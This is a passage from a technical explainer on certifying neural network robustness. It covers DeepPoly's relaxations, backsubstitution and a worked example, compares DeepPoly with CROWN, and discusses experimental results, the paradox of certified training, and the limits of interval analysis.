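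The soundness proof is short. Assume l ≤ x ≤ u, with l < 0 < u and λ between 0 and 1.

- If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0. The lower line is at most 0 because λ·x ≤ 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because x ≥ l.
- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x. The lower line is at most x because λ ≤ 1. The upper line is at least x if x·(u - l) ≤ u·(x - l), which simplifies to x·(-l) ≤ u·(-l). This holds because x ≤ u and -l is positive.

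For any point in γ(a), the invariant puts x between l and u, so adding the coordinate y = ReLU(x) gives a point that satisfies both new constraints. This point also satisfies all the old constraints, which the rule leaves unchanged. The invariant also holds for y, because λ·x is never below λ·l and the upper line never rises above u.

When λ is chosen by area, a small change in the input bounds can cause a large change in the output bounds, as *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) points out. If x ranges over [-2, 2], DeepPoly uses λ = 0 and gives y the bounds [0, 2]. If the upper bound of x rises to 2.01, λ switches to 1 and the bounds of y become [-2, 2.01]. Later analysers optimise λ for the property to be proved.

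### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

Sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions, convex (curving upwards) for negative inputs and concave (curving downwards) for positive ones. Let g be either function. Since g is increasing, its output range on [l, u] is exactly [g(l), g(u)], and DeepPoly uses these values as the numerical bounds.

The lower line always starts at the left end point of the graph, (l, g(l)), and the upper line ends at the right end point, (u, g(u)). For each line's slope, DeepPoly uses either the slope of the chord between the end points, (g(u) - g(l))/(u - l), or the smaller of the graph's slopes at those points, min(g'(l), g'(u)), which DeepZ always uses.

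| Input range | Slope of the lower line | Slope of the upper line |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive values (l > 0) | chord | smaller end slope |
| No positive values (u ≤ 0) | smaller end slope | chord |
| Any other range | smaller end slope | smaller end slope |

For positive inputs, the chord is a lower bound because the graph is concave there and never falls below its chord. For negative inputs, the graph is convex and never rises above its chord, so the chord is an upper bound. In the remaining cases DeepPoly, like DeepZ, uses the smaller of the slopes at the two endpoints, which gives a valid bound whatever the curvature.

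On [1, 2], tanh has slope 0.42 at x = 1 and 0.07 at x = 2, and the chord between these points has slope 0.20. DeepZ's parallelogram is 0.13 high along its whole width. DeepPoly's region has the same height at x = 1 but narrows to a point at x = 2, so it has half the area. When the input range includes both negative and positive values, DeepPoly's two lines are the same as DeepZ's.

Max pooling computes y = max(x_j) over a small group of variables. If one variable's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, that variable is always the maximum, and DeepPoly sets y equal to it. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the variable with the highest lower bound as the lower expression, which is valid because the maximum is at least as large as every variable in the group. It uses the largest upper bound as the upper expression, because the maximum can't exceed it. For example, if the group consists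 of one variable in [0, 3] and another, x_k, in [1, 2], then y ≥ x_k and y ≤ 3, with numerical bounds [1, 3]. The upper expression is a constant, so it doesn't preserve any relation between the maximum and the network's inputs.

DeepPoly's domain can handle other operations, given sound linear upper and lower bounds for them. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found such bounds for LSTMs, which are networks that process sequences such as speech. An LSTM multiplies the sigmoid of one variable by the tanh of another, and no simple formula gives the best planes above and below the resulting surface. For the lower plane, they sample points on the surface and use linear programming to fit a plane below them. This plane may rise above the surface between samples, so they lower it by the most it rises above the surface anywhere.

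### Affine steps and backsubstitution

For an affine step y = b + w1·x1 + ... + wk·xk, DeepPoly uses the right-hand side as both the lower and the upper expression for y. This rule is exact because the new description contains precisely the points of the old one, each extended by the correct value of y.

The next ReLU rule needs numerical bounds on y, however. DeepPoly could compute them from the numerical bounds of x1 to xk, as interval analysis does, but this would discard the relations between those variables. Instead it uses backsubstitution. To find the lower bound of y, it proceeds as follows:

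1. Start with the lower expression for y.
2. Replace each variable x_j that has a positive coefficient by its lower expression A_j, and each variable that has a negative coefficient by its upper expression B_j. Then collect terms.
3. Repeat step 2 until no variables remain. The constant that is left is the lower bound.

For the upper bound, DeepPoly starts with the upper expression and swaps A_j and B_j in step 2. The sign rule is necessary because, as *Certified but Private* (2026) explains for CROWN, a closely related method, multiplying by a negative number flips an inequality. From x_j ≤ B_j it follows that -3·x_j ≥ -3·B_j, so an upper expression is needed to bound a negative term from below. As a formula, one round of step 2 replaces v + (sum of w_j·x_j) by

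v + (sum of max(0, w_j)·A_j(x) + min(0, w_j)·B_j(x)).

The procedure always ends, because expressions refer only to earlier variables and the inputs have constant bounds. It is also sound, because at every point of γ(a) each round replaces the current expression with one that is no larger, so the final constant is no larger than y. The same argument shows that the affine rule preserves the invariant.

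### The running network

Both inputs range over [-1, 1]. The table gives everything DeepPoly computes for the running example network. Where it lists a single expression, the lower and upper expressions are the same.

| Variable | Lower expression | Upper expression | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | same | [-2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 - x2 | same | [-2, 2] |
| x5 | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5·x4 + 1 | [0, 2] |
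| x7 | x5 + x6 | same | [0, 3] |
| x8 | x5 - x6 | same | [-2, 2] |
| x9 | x7 | same | [0, 3] |
| x10 | 0 | 0.5·x8 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | same | [1, 5.5] |
| x12 | x10 | same | [0, 2] |
| x13 | x11 - x12 | same | [1, 4] |

The first two ReLUs have inputs in [-2, 2], so λ = 0 and λ = 1 give equal areas. DeepPoly uses λ = 0 in a tie, so x5 and x6 get the lower expression 0.

Backsubstitution first makes a difference at x7. Its upper bound comes from

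x7 = x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

When DeepPoly replaces x3 with x1 + x2 and x4 with x1 - x2, the x2 terms cancel. Without backsubstitution, the bounds of x5 and x6 would give x7 ≤ 2 + 2 = 4. The lower bound of x7 is 0 because x5 and x6 both have the lower expression 0.

The signs differ in x8 = x5 - x6. For the upper bound, DeepPoly replaces x5 by its upper expression and x6 by its lower one:

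x8 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 - 0 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 2.

For the lower bound it does the opposite:

x8 ≥ 0 - (0.5·x4 + 1) = -0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 - 1 ≥ -2.

Because x7 is never below 0, the ReLU that computes x9 is stable and DeepPoly represents it exactly. DeepZ's bounds for x7 were [-1, 3], so it had to approximate this ReLU. The ReLU that computes x10 is unstable and again gives a tie, so the lower expression for x10 is 0.

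The upper bound on x11 takes the most steps:

x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 ≤ x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 = 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2

≤ 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 = x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 ≤ 5.5.

Adding the numerical upper bounds of x9 and x10 would have given 6.

DeepPoly now has x11 in [1, 5.5] and x12 in [0, 2]. Subtracting these ranges puts the margin in [-1, 5.5], which proves nothing. So DeepPoly treats the margin as a new neuron, x13 = x11 - x12, and substitutes backwards from it:

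x13 = (x9 + x10 + 1) - x10 = x9 + 1 = x7 + 1 = x5 + x6 + 1 ≥ 1.

The upper bound is x1 + 3 ≤ 4, so the margin is in [1, 4]. DeepPoly has therefore proved that the network assigns class 1 to every input in the square.

The lower bound of 1 is exact and tighter than DeepZ's 0.25. The upper bound of 4 is the same as DeepZ's and above the true maximum of 3.

### Where the remaining error comes from

The upper bound of 3 on x7 is also too high, since x7 never exceeds 2, even though both the affine rule and the substitutions are exact here. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, x3 and x4 are both 1, so the true ReLU outputs x5 and x6 are also 1, but their constraints allow each of them to be 1.5. So γ(a) contains a point with x7 = 3, which no execution can produce. The ReLU rule added this point, and the affine rule kept it, because an exact rule adds no new points but doesn't remove those that earlier rules added.

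When each layer depends only on the previous one, backsubstitution finds the exact minimum of an expression over γ(a). Suppose the expression contains 3·x_j, where x_j belongs to the latest layer in the expression. The term is smallest when x_j equals A_j(x). For every allowed choice of the earlier variables, A_j never exceeds B_j, so γ(a) contains a point where x_j takes this value. Replacing x_j by A_j therefore leaves the minimum unchanged. The same reasoning applies to negative coefficients and upper expressions.

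*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* notes that the order of substitution affects precision. This matters when a network has shortcuts between layers. For example, let x = ReLU(w) with w in [-2, 2], and let y = x + 1, so y - x is always 1. Replacing y first gives x + 1 - x = 1. Replacing both variables at once gives (x + 1) - (0.5·w + 1) = x - 0.5·w, and the resulting lower bound is only -1.

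In a layered network, all the error comes from DeepPoly's linear bounds on the activation functions and max pools. DeepPoly chooses λ for each ReLU to minimise the area of the relaxation, before bounding the margin. Salman and colleagues therefore treat it as a greedy algorithm for a larger optimisation problem.

In the running network, this choice can determine whether the proof succeeds. Adding 0.01 to both x3 and x4 changes their ranges to [-1.99, 2.01], which breaks the tie, so DeepPoly uses λ = 1 for both ReLUs. The lower expression for x7 is then x3 + x4 = 2·x1 + 0.02, whose minimum is -1.98. Since x7 now has bounds of about -1.98 and 3.02, the next ReLU is unstable and also gets λ = 1. The lower bound on the margin falls from 1 to -0.98 and the proof fails, although the true minimum is still 1. DeepZ's bound stays close to 0.25 because its slope varies smoothly with l and u.

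### What backsubstitution costs

In a network with L layers of at most n neurons, DeepPoly takes O(n²) operations to carry one neuron's expression back through one affine layer, because it combines up to n coefficients with up to n weights each. Going back through all the layers takes O(n²·L). Singh and colleagues identify this process as the slowest part of the analysis. The ReLU rule takes constant time per neuron because the bounds it needs are already stored.

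DeepPoly repeats backsubstitution for every neuron in every layer. For a network with L layers of at most n neurons each, this takes O(n³·L²) time in total, while an ordinary run of the network takes O(n²·L). The neurons in a layer don't depend on each other, however, so DeepPoly can process them in parallel.

Singh and colleagues suggest two ways to save time. DeepPoly can apply full backsubstitution to only some neurons, or it can stop backsubstitution at an earlier layer and insert that layer's numerical bounds. In the running example, stopping at x5 and x6 gives the looser bound x7 ≤ 4.

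*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a variant that also stops early but keeps more information. It assumes that the analyser has already bounded each neuron in the stopping layer by linear functions of the network's inputs. The analyser substitutes these functions, instead of numbers, to get an expression in the inputs directly. In the version that needs the least computation, it goes back only one layer each time.

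Another shortcut, CROWN-IBP, computes the bounds of all hidden neurons with interval analysis and uses backsubstitution only for the network's outputs. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, its precision in practice lies between those of interval analysis and DeepPoly, although neither ordering holds in every case. On the running network, CROWN-IBP would give the same margin bounds as DeepPoly if it kept DeepPoly's tie rule. Interval analysis puts x7 in [0, 4], which shows that the next ReLU is stable, and backsubstitution from the margin then gives [1, 4] as before.

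Full backsubstitution may often be more work than necessary. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, tested a new variant called SkipPoly on 32 networks. It was as precise as DeepPoly on all of them and at least as fast on half.

### CROWN, a closely related method

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN shortly before the DeepPoly paper appeared. CROWN generalises Fast-Lin by allowing the lines above and below an activation function to have different slopes. Singh and colleagues compare DeepPoly with Fast-Lin but not with CROWN.

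On ReLU networks, CROWN and DeepPoly are almost the same algorithm. CROWN uses the same upper line and a lower line a·x, where a is 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area. It substitutes backwards with the same sign rule and requires the same total computation. Zhang and colleagues also suggest bounding the margin directly. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, groups Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly together because each replaces the two lower sides of the ReLU triangle with one line.

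In both CROWN and DeepPoly, backward substitution gives a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the inputs. For an L-infinity ball, CROWN minimises this bound with the same formula as Fast-Lin, and DeepPoly gets the same number by replacing each input with its lower or upper bound. Zhang and colleagues also cover other balls, such as the L2 ball, which limits the straight-line distance from the original input. For the L2 ball, the formula uses the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients instead of the sum of their absolute values. DeepPoly's input regions are boxes, but the width of the range can differ from pixel to pixel.

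The methods break ties differently. When u = -l, CROWN sets a = 1, while DeepPoly sets λ = 0. On the running network this changes the outcome. CROWN's lower expressions for x5 and x6 are x3 and x4, so x7 has the bounds [-2, 3], and the margin satisfies

x13 = x9 + 1 ≥ x7 + 1 ≥ x3 + x4 + 1 = 2·x1 + 1 ≥ -1.

CROWN therefore fails to certify a network that Fast-Lin certifies with a bound of 0.25. Exact ties should be very rare with trained weights, so this difference between CROWN and DeepPoly matters little in practice.

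CROWN and DeepPoly differ more substantially for sigmoid and tanh. When the input range includes both negative and positive values, CROWN's upper line passes through the curve's left end point and is tangent to the curve at some d ≥ 0. Its lower line passes through the right end point and is tangent at some d ≤ 0. Finding d requires a binary search, whereas DeepPoly's slopes come from a simple formula, but the resulting region can be much smaller. For tanh on [-2, 2], the vertical distance between CROWN's lines is 0.40, compared with 1.65 between DeepPoly's. However, CROWN's upper line reaches 1.36 at the right end, although tanh never exceeds 1.

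Zhang and colleagues also allow quadratic functions as bounds. These can follow a curve more closely than linear functions, but minimising the resulting expression is generally a non-convex problem, which is much harder to solve. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using a linear function on one side and a quadratic one on the other.

DeepPoly went further than CROWN in other respects. It has a rule for max pooling, and Singh and colleagues applied DeepPoly to convolutional networks, while the experiments in the main CROWN paper used only fully connected ones. Salman and colleagues single out DeepPoly and DeepZ for accounting for floating-point rounding.

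CROWN's experiments measure what the choice between slopes 0 and 1 adds to Fast-Lin. Zhang and colleagues measured certified radii as in the Fast-Lin experiments, with 100 test images and a random wrong label for each, and left out misclassified images. The table shows the average radii and computing times for L-infinity balls.

| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Improvement | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
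|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.53 s | 3.57 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 8.98 s | 16.66 s |

So the area rule helps on average, though it can fail on particular networks. These gains should carry over to DeepPoly, because its bounds for ReLU networks match CROWN's except at ties, and Fast-Lin's bounds match DeepZ's.

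Later tools kept the backward substitution and improved the lines. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes how researchers extended CROWN to other architectures and used gradient ascent to choose the slope of the lower line. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) presents this layer-by-layer substitution as the core of α,β-CROWN, a current verifier, and applies it to ReLU and other functions such as sine.

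## What DeepPoly could certify, and how training changed the answer

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They counted only the images the network classified correctly, so a verified robustness of 80% means DeepPoly proved 80% of those images robust. The networks had between 610 and 88,500 hidden units.

### Results on fully connected networks

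On the smallest MNIST network, all four analysers (DeepPoly, DeepZ, Fast-Lin and AI2) ran on a single thread at six perturbation radii from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved robustness most often. The remaining experiments compared parallel versions of DeepPoly and DeepZ. The table gives verified robustness.

| Dataset and network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
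| MNIST, FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, FFNNBig | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, FFNNSmall | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, FFNNBig | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

DeepPoly was also faster on all of these networks, by a factor of up to seven on the smallest CIFAR-10 network.

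But the radii were small. CIFAR-10 stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A ball of radius 0.001 around a CIFAR-10 image therefore contains no other image that the format can store.

DeepPoly's lead on the ReLU networks is partly self-reinforcing, because tighter bounds on one layer leave fewer unstable ReLUs to approximate in the next. Singh and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs on two MNIST networks and found fewer with DeepPoly at every radius.

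The gap on the tanh network has a different cause. DeepPoly's bounding lines for tanh are tighter than DeepZ's only when a neuron's possible inputs all have the same sign, so the difference must start at such neurons and add up over six layers. Both the sigmoid and tanh networks had been trained on PGD attacks, which probably made them more robust.

### Where DeepPoly did not win

The convolutional networks gave a more mixed picture. The largest ones all came from DiffAI training.

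| Dataset and network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

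Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly as "always more precise than all three competing tools", but in the second row a competing tool did better by about one image. DeepZ also proved slightly more than DeepPoly on a small DiffAI-trained MNIST network at radii up to 0.10, but at 0.12 it proved 53% to DeepPoly's 70%.

They don't explain these exceptions, but the two ReLU rules make them possible. For an unstable ReLU with inputs in [-2, 2], DeepZ allows outputs between 1 and 2 at x = 2, while DeepPoly, with its lower line at zero, allows outputs between 0 and 2. At x = -2, DeepZ allows outputs between -1 and 0, while DeepPoly allows only 0. DeepPoly's region is never larger in area, but it does not lie inside DeepZ's. If the worst case for the margin occurs where x is large, DeepZ can give the better bound.

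Singh and colleagues say DeepPoly takes longer on the small convolutional networks because DeepZ's representation takes better advantage of sparsity. A neuron in a convolutional layer reads only a small patch of the previous layer, so most coefficients in its expression are zero. The same explanation presumably holds for the large convolutional networks.

Most of the decline at ε = 0.3 seems to come from the analysis rather than the network. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which developed DeepPoly, later published results at this radius for an MNIST network that was also called ConvBig and also trained with DiffAI. The network classified 929 of the first 1,000 test images correctly, and at most 804 of these could be robust. A newer analyser, which relaxes several neurons jointly, certified 775, or 83% of the 929. This may not be the same network as the one in the DeepPoly paper, because the lab lists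 48,064 units and the paper lists 34,688.

### A proof about rotations

Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove that the 610-unit network recognises one MNIST image of a 3 when it is rotated. The proof covered every image produced by changing each pixel by up to 0.001 and then rotating the result by any angle between -45 and 65 degrees. Rotation moves pixels to positions between the grid points, so the rotation program interpolates between neighbouring pixels.

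DeepPoly needs a range for each pixel. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* computes these ranges by running interval analysis on the rotation program, with the angle as an interval. Over the full 110 degrees, the ranges are so wide that the box they form contains many images that are not rotated 3s, and the proof fails. Splitting the angles into 10,000 pieces makes the box more accurate, but the proof still fails because a single box that covers every rotation also contains too many other images.

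The successful attempt used 220 boxes, each covering half a degree. To compute each box, it split the half degree into 300 smaller intervals, ran interval analysis on each, and took the smallest box containing all 300 results. DeepPoly then certified all 220 boxes, which together cover every angle. The whole proof took about eight minutes. An attempt that used 220 boxes without the smaller intervals failed.

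According to Singh and colleagues, this was the first robustness proof for rotations with interpolation. The proof covers a single image, and each further parameter, such as a shift or a change of scale, would multiply the number of boxes.

### Two networks for the same function

An analyser's success depends on a network's weights as well as on the function the network computes. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with a function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 after that. Two simple networks compute it exactly. For x between 0 and 2 the true output range is [0, 1], but the analysers return different bounds for the two networks.

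| Network | Interval analysis | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(1 - ReLU(x)) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 - ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1) | [-1, 2] | [-1, 1] |

In the second network, two ReLU outputs have to cancel for the result to stay at 0 beyond x = 1. Interval analysis does not capture this cancellation. DeepPoly captures part of it, but it bounds ReLU(x - 1) from below by 0, so its lower bound on the output is 1 - x, which has a minimum of -1. The first network needs no cancellation, and both analysers bound its output exactly.

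Nothing in ordinary training favors the first kind of network over the second. The same is true of training on attacks, which uses only the outputs for particular inputs. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, measured the consequence on a convolutional MNIST network trained on PGD attacks of radius 0.3. The network withstood PGD on 91.0% of the test images, but the best of five analyses, CROWN, certified only 11.9%. When they trained the same architecture for certification, the certified share was between 69.8% and 86.8%, depending on the training method.

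### Training on the bounds

Certified training puts the analyser inside the training loop. For each training image, the analyser bounds every class score over the ball. The training program then feeds the worst case, the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for all the others, into the usual loss function. The loss is small only if the correct class still scores well above the others. Because the bounds are functions of the weights, gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve them.

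Researchers have tried many ways of computing the bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest and uses the interval rules throughout.

DiffAI, from 2018, can train with descriptions that lie between boxes and zonotopes. The version that Jovanović and colleagues call hBox bounds an unstable ReLU's output by the interval [0, u] and drops its dependence on earlier neurons, but keeps exact expressions for affine steps and stable ReLUs. Its bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's.

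CROWN-IBP backsubstitutes only from the outputs, which avoids most of CROWN's computation. CROWN ran out of memory in the CROWN-IBP paper's CIFAR-10 experiment. The full CROWN-IBP method starts training with the backsubstituted bounds and gradually shifts to plain interval bounds.

Several groups found that this kind of training often produced the highest certified robustness when it used IBP, the loosest method. Singh and colleagues had expected DeepPoly's tighter rules to improve the training, which seems reasonable because replacing a looser analyser with a tighter one can only raise a network's certified score.

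### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues compared five kinds of bounds, using the same kind for training and certification. To measure tightness, they ran each analysis on an ordinarily trained MNIST network and plotted the share of certified images against the radius. The table reports tightness as the average radius that each analysis can certify per image, which is roughly the area under this curve. The last three columns give certified robustness after training, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

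| Bounds | Average certified radius, ordinary network | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.007 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 0.018 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds throughout | 0.022 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 0.030 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 22.8% |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | 0.034 | 70.2% | 57.3% | out of memory |

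On an ordinary network, DeepPoly certifies nearly five times the radius of IBP, but as a training method it comes last or next to last on both MNIST networks. Only one result across the study's six combinations of dataset and network beat IBP. CROWN-IBP bounds reached 41.1%, against 40.4% for IBP, on a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

In principle, tighter bounds should not lead to worse networks. If analysis A certifies every image that analysis B does, whatever the weights, then A's best possible score is at least as high as B's, because A certifies at least as many images even with the weights that are best for B. hBox certifies every image that IBP does, yet training with hBox produced worse networks. Gradient descent must therefore not be reaching the good weights.

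Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons, discontinuity and sensitivity. Discontinuity means that a bound can jump when a weight changes slightly, as it does when the area rule switches lower lines. Their example network takes one input x in [-1, 1] and outputs 1 + ReLU(x + w), where w is the trainable parameter. As w rises past 0, CROWN's lower bound on the output drops from 1 to about 0, although the true minimum stays at 1. Gradient descent follows local slopes, and the slope just before a jump does not reflect it.

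hBox jumps at the point where a ReLU becomes stable and its exact expression replaces the interval. IBP and DeepZ never jump. In DeepZ, the slope u/(u - l) approaches 1 as l rises to 0 and approaches 0 as u falls to 0, so its lines merge smoothly into the exact cases.

Sensitivity concerns the shape of the loss between jumps. Shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ and follow the output bounds as functions of δ. With IBP, these functions consist of straight pieces. With DeepZ and CROWN, every unstable ReLU brings in the fraction u/(u - l), whose top and bottom both depend on δ. Adding up many fractions with different denominators gives a ratio of polynomials of very high degree. For layers of M neurons, the degree can reach

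2·3^B·M^(B+1), where B is one less than the number of ReLU layers.

With two ReLU layers of 100 neurons, that is at most 60,000. The actual curves may be much simpler, but functions of this type can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of discontinuity in a controlled experiment, loosening IBP by widening each interval before a ReLU. In one version they added a constant ω to each side. In the others they added an amount between 0 and ω that repeatedly rose and jumped back, and they varied how often it jumped. With ω = 1, training reached 80.0% with the constant, 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with the most frequent jumps. The versions with jumps are all tighter than the constant one, so looseness can't explain the drop to 57.0%. With ω = 0.01, however, even the most frequent jumps did no harm, so small jumps seem tolerable.

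The evidence on sensitivity is less direct. It rests mainly on DeepZ, which is continuous but sensitive and gave worse training results than IBP in all six settings. The two properties also don't predict how the methods rank. CROWN-IBP bounds are both discontinuous and sensitive, but on the fully connected MNIST network they did much better than hBox, which is discontinuous but not sensitive. The two properties plausibly explain why IBP does best, but something else also affects the results.

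The tighter bounds were hard to repair. For example, always using y ≥ x as CROWN's lower line removes the switch between lines but creates a new jump at u = 0. Removing that jump makes the bounds much looser. None of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

Changing the training procedure has worked better. The full CROWN-IBP method, which gradually shifts to intervals, often outperforms IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights smooths out its jumps and makes training with tight relaxations effective. This supports the view that the obstacle lies in the optimisation.

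### The price in ordinary accuracy

Certified training makes networks less accurate on unperturbed images, though the loss is modest on MNIST. The DiffAI-trained ConvBig network in the list from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab classified 92.9% of the first 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 98.0% for a small undefended network.

On CIFAR-10 the loss of accuracy is severe. The best certified result at radius 8/255 that Baader and colleagues cited in 2019 came from an IBP-trained network, which classified 49.49% of the images correctly and was certified on 32.04%. Networks trained only for accuracy classified more than 95% correctly. Mirman and colleagues report that the best certified accuracy had reached 60.5% by 2021, but at the much smaller radius of 2/255.

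The DeepPoly paper's measure of verified robustness can hide this loss because it leaves out misclassified images. The SRI Lab also lists a CIFAR-10 network with certified training that classified only 289 of 1,000 images correctly. The lab's analyser certified 249 of those 289 at 8/255, which would be a verified robustness of 86% by the paper's measure but is 24.9% of all the images.

Research on certified training now uses the second measure, called certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it as the share of the whole validation set for which a verifier proves robustness. The paper also reports ordinary accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper limit on certified accuracy.

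The benchmarks have stayed small. The same paper uses seven-layer convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and describes this as the usual setting in recent work. It trains the certified network with the help of a second network, the teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) takes a similar approach, using teachers that resist attacks well.

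### What intervals can certify in principle

The poor results on CIFAR-10 raise the question whether accurate networks that interval analysis can certify exist at all. Baader and colleagues proved that they do. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network n with the following property. For every box B in the region, if the true range of f on B is [l, u], interval analysis of n on B returns an interval that

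- lies inside [l - δ, u + δ], and
- contains [l + δ, u - δ].

The same network n works for every box, including single points, so it also approximates f itself to within δ. A trained network is continuous, so it can serve as f. Therefore, for any accurate and robust network, there is another that is practically as accurate and whose robustness interval analysis can prove, provided the margins are larger than the error that δ allows.

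The proof cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network clips its output at the end, so interval analysis never returns more than the slice's height. On a box where f ranges from l to u, the networks for slices well below l output the full slice height everywhere, and those for slices well above u output zero. Interval analysis computes both exactly. Only the two slices nearest to l and the two nearest to u can add error, so each end of the computed interval is off by at most δ.

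This construction is not a practical way to build networks. It covers the input region with a fine grid and adds a group of neurons for each suitable block of grid cells, which would require far too many neurons for images with 784 pixels. Baader and colleagues say that they prove only that such networks exist, and leave open how large they have to be and how hard they are to find.

The impossibility result of Mirman and colleagues for three points is compatible with this theorem because it concerns a stronger requirement. Suppose the points -2, 0 and 2 on a line are labeled negative, positive and negative. A perfect classifier would be one that interval analysis can prove correct on every ball of radius below 1 around each point. Its output must be negative just to the left of -1 and positive just to the right, so it is 0 at -1, and likewise at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever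 a ReLU network gives two inputs the same output, there is a smaller interval strictly between them on which interval analysis cannot exclude that output. Here it cannot exclude 0 on some interval [a, b] with -1 < a and b < 1. That interval lies inside a ball of radius below 1 around the middle point, so interval analysis cannot prove that the output is positive throughout that ball, as a perfect classifier requires.

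For any fixed radius below 1, some network is provably robust, though every network falls short of radius 1 itself. At radius 0.9, for example, the function 1 - |x| is at least 0.1 on the ball around 0 and at most -0.1 on the balls around the other two points. By the theorem of Baader and colleagues with δ = 0.05, some network close to this function is provably robust at that radius.

The limit for networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive, because it holds at every fixed radius α below 1. The points are the even numbers with alternating labels, and 2/α + 5 of them (rounded up) are enough to rule out an interval proof, which is nine points for α = 0.5. Robust one-hidden-layer networks exist for any number of points, so the restriction comes entirely from the analysis. A second hidden layer removes the restriction, since Mirman and colleagues credit *Interval Universal Approximation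 for Neural Networks* (2020) with a proof that two hidden layers are enough for approximation that intervals can certify. The same work shows that converting an arbitrary network into such a form is NP-hard.

Mirman and colleagues' theorems probably do not explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on the benchmarks above, although the team believes they do. The three-point theorem applies only when the balls nearly touch, and two CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes almost always differ by far more than 16/255 in some pixel. The shallow-network theorem does not cover the deeper networks that researchers train. The size of the networks and the difficulty of optimising them are more likely causes, which agrees with the experiments on the paradox.

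## Choosing better slopes, and the limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Certified training fits the network to the analyser, and researchers have also fitted the analyser to a finished network, starting with the slope λ of DeepPoly's lower lines. Any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, but DeepPoly chooses it by an area rule that doesn't depend on how later layers use the neuron.

### When the smallest area gives the wrong line

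Let y = ReLU(x) with x in [-1, 1], and suppose the analyser needs a lower bound on y - 0.5·x. This expression equals half the absolute value of x, so its exact minimum is 0. With the lower line y ≥ λ·x, the analyser gets

y - 0.5·x ≥ (λ - 0.5)·x ≥ -|λ - 0.5|.

Slopes 0 and 1 both give -0.5, while slope 0.5 gives the exact value. The area rule can't distinguish between these slopes, because here every slope from 0 to 1 encloses the same area. The best slope also depends on the expression being bounded. For the same ReLU and input range, it is 0 for y and 1 for y - x.

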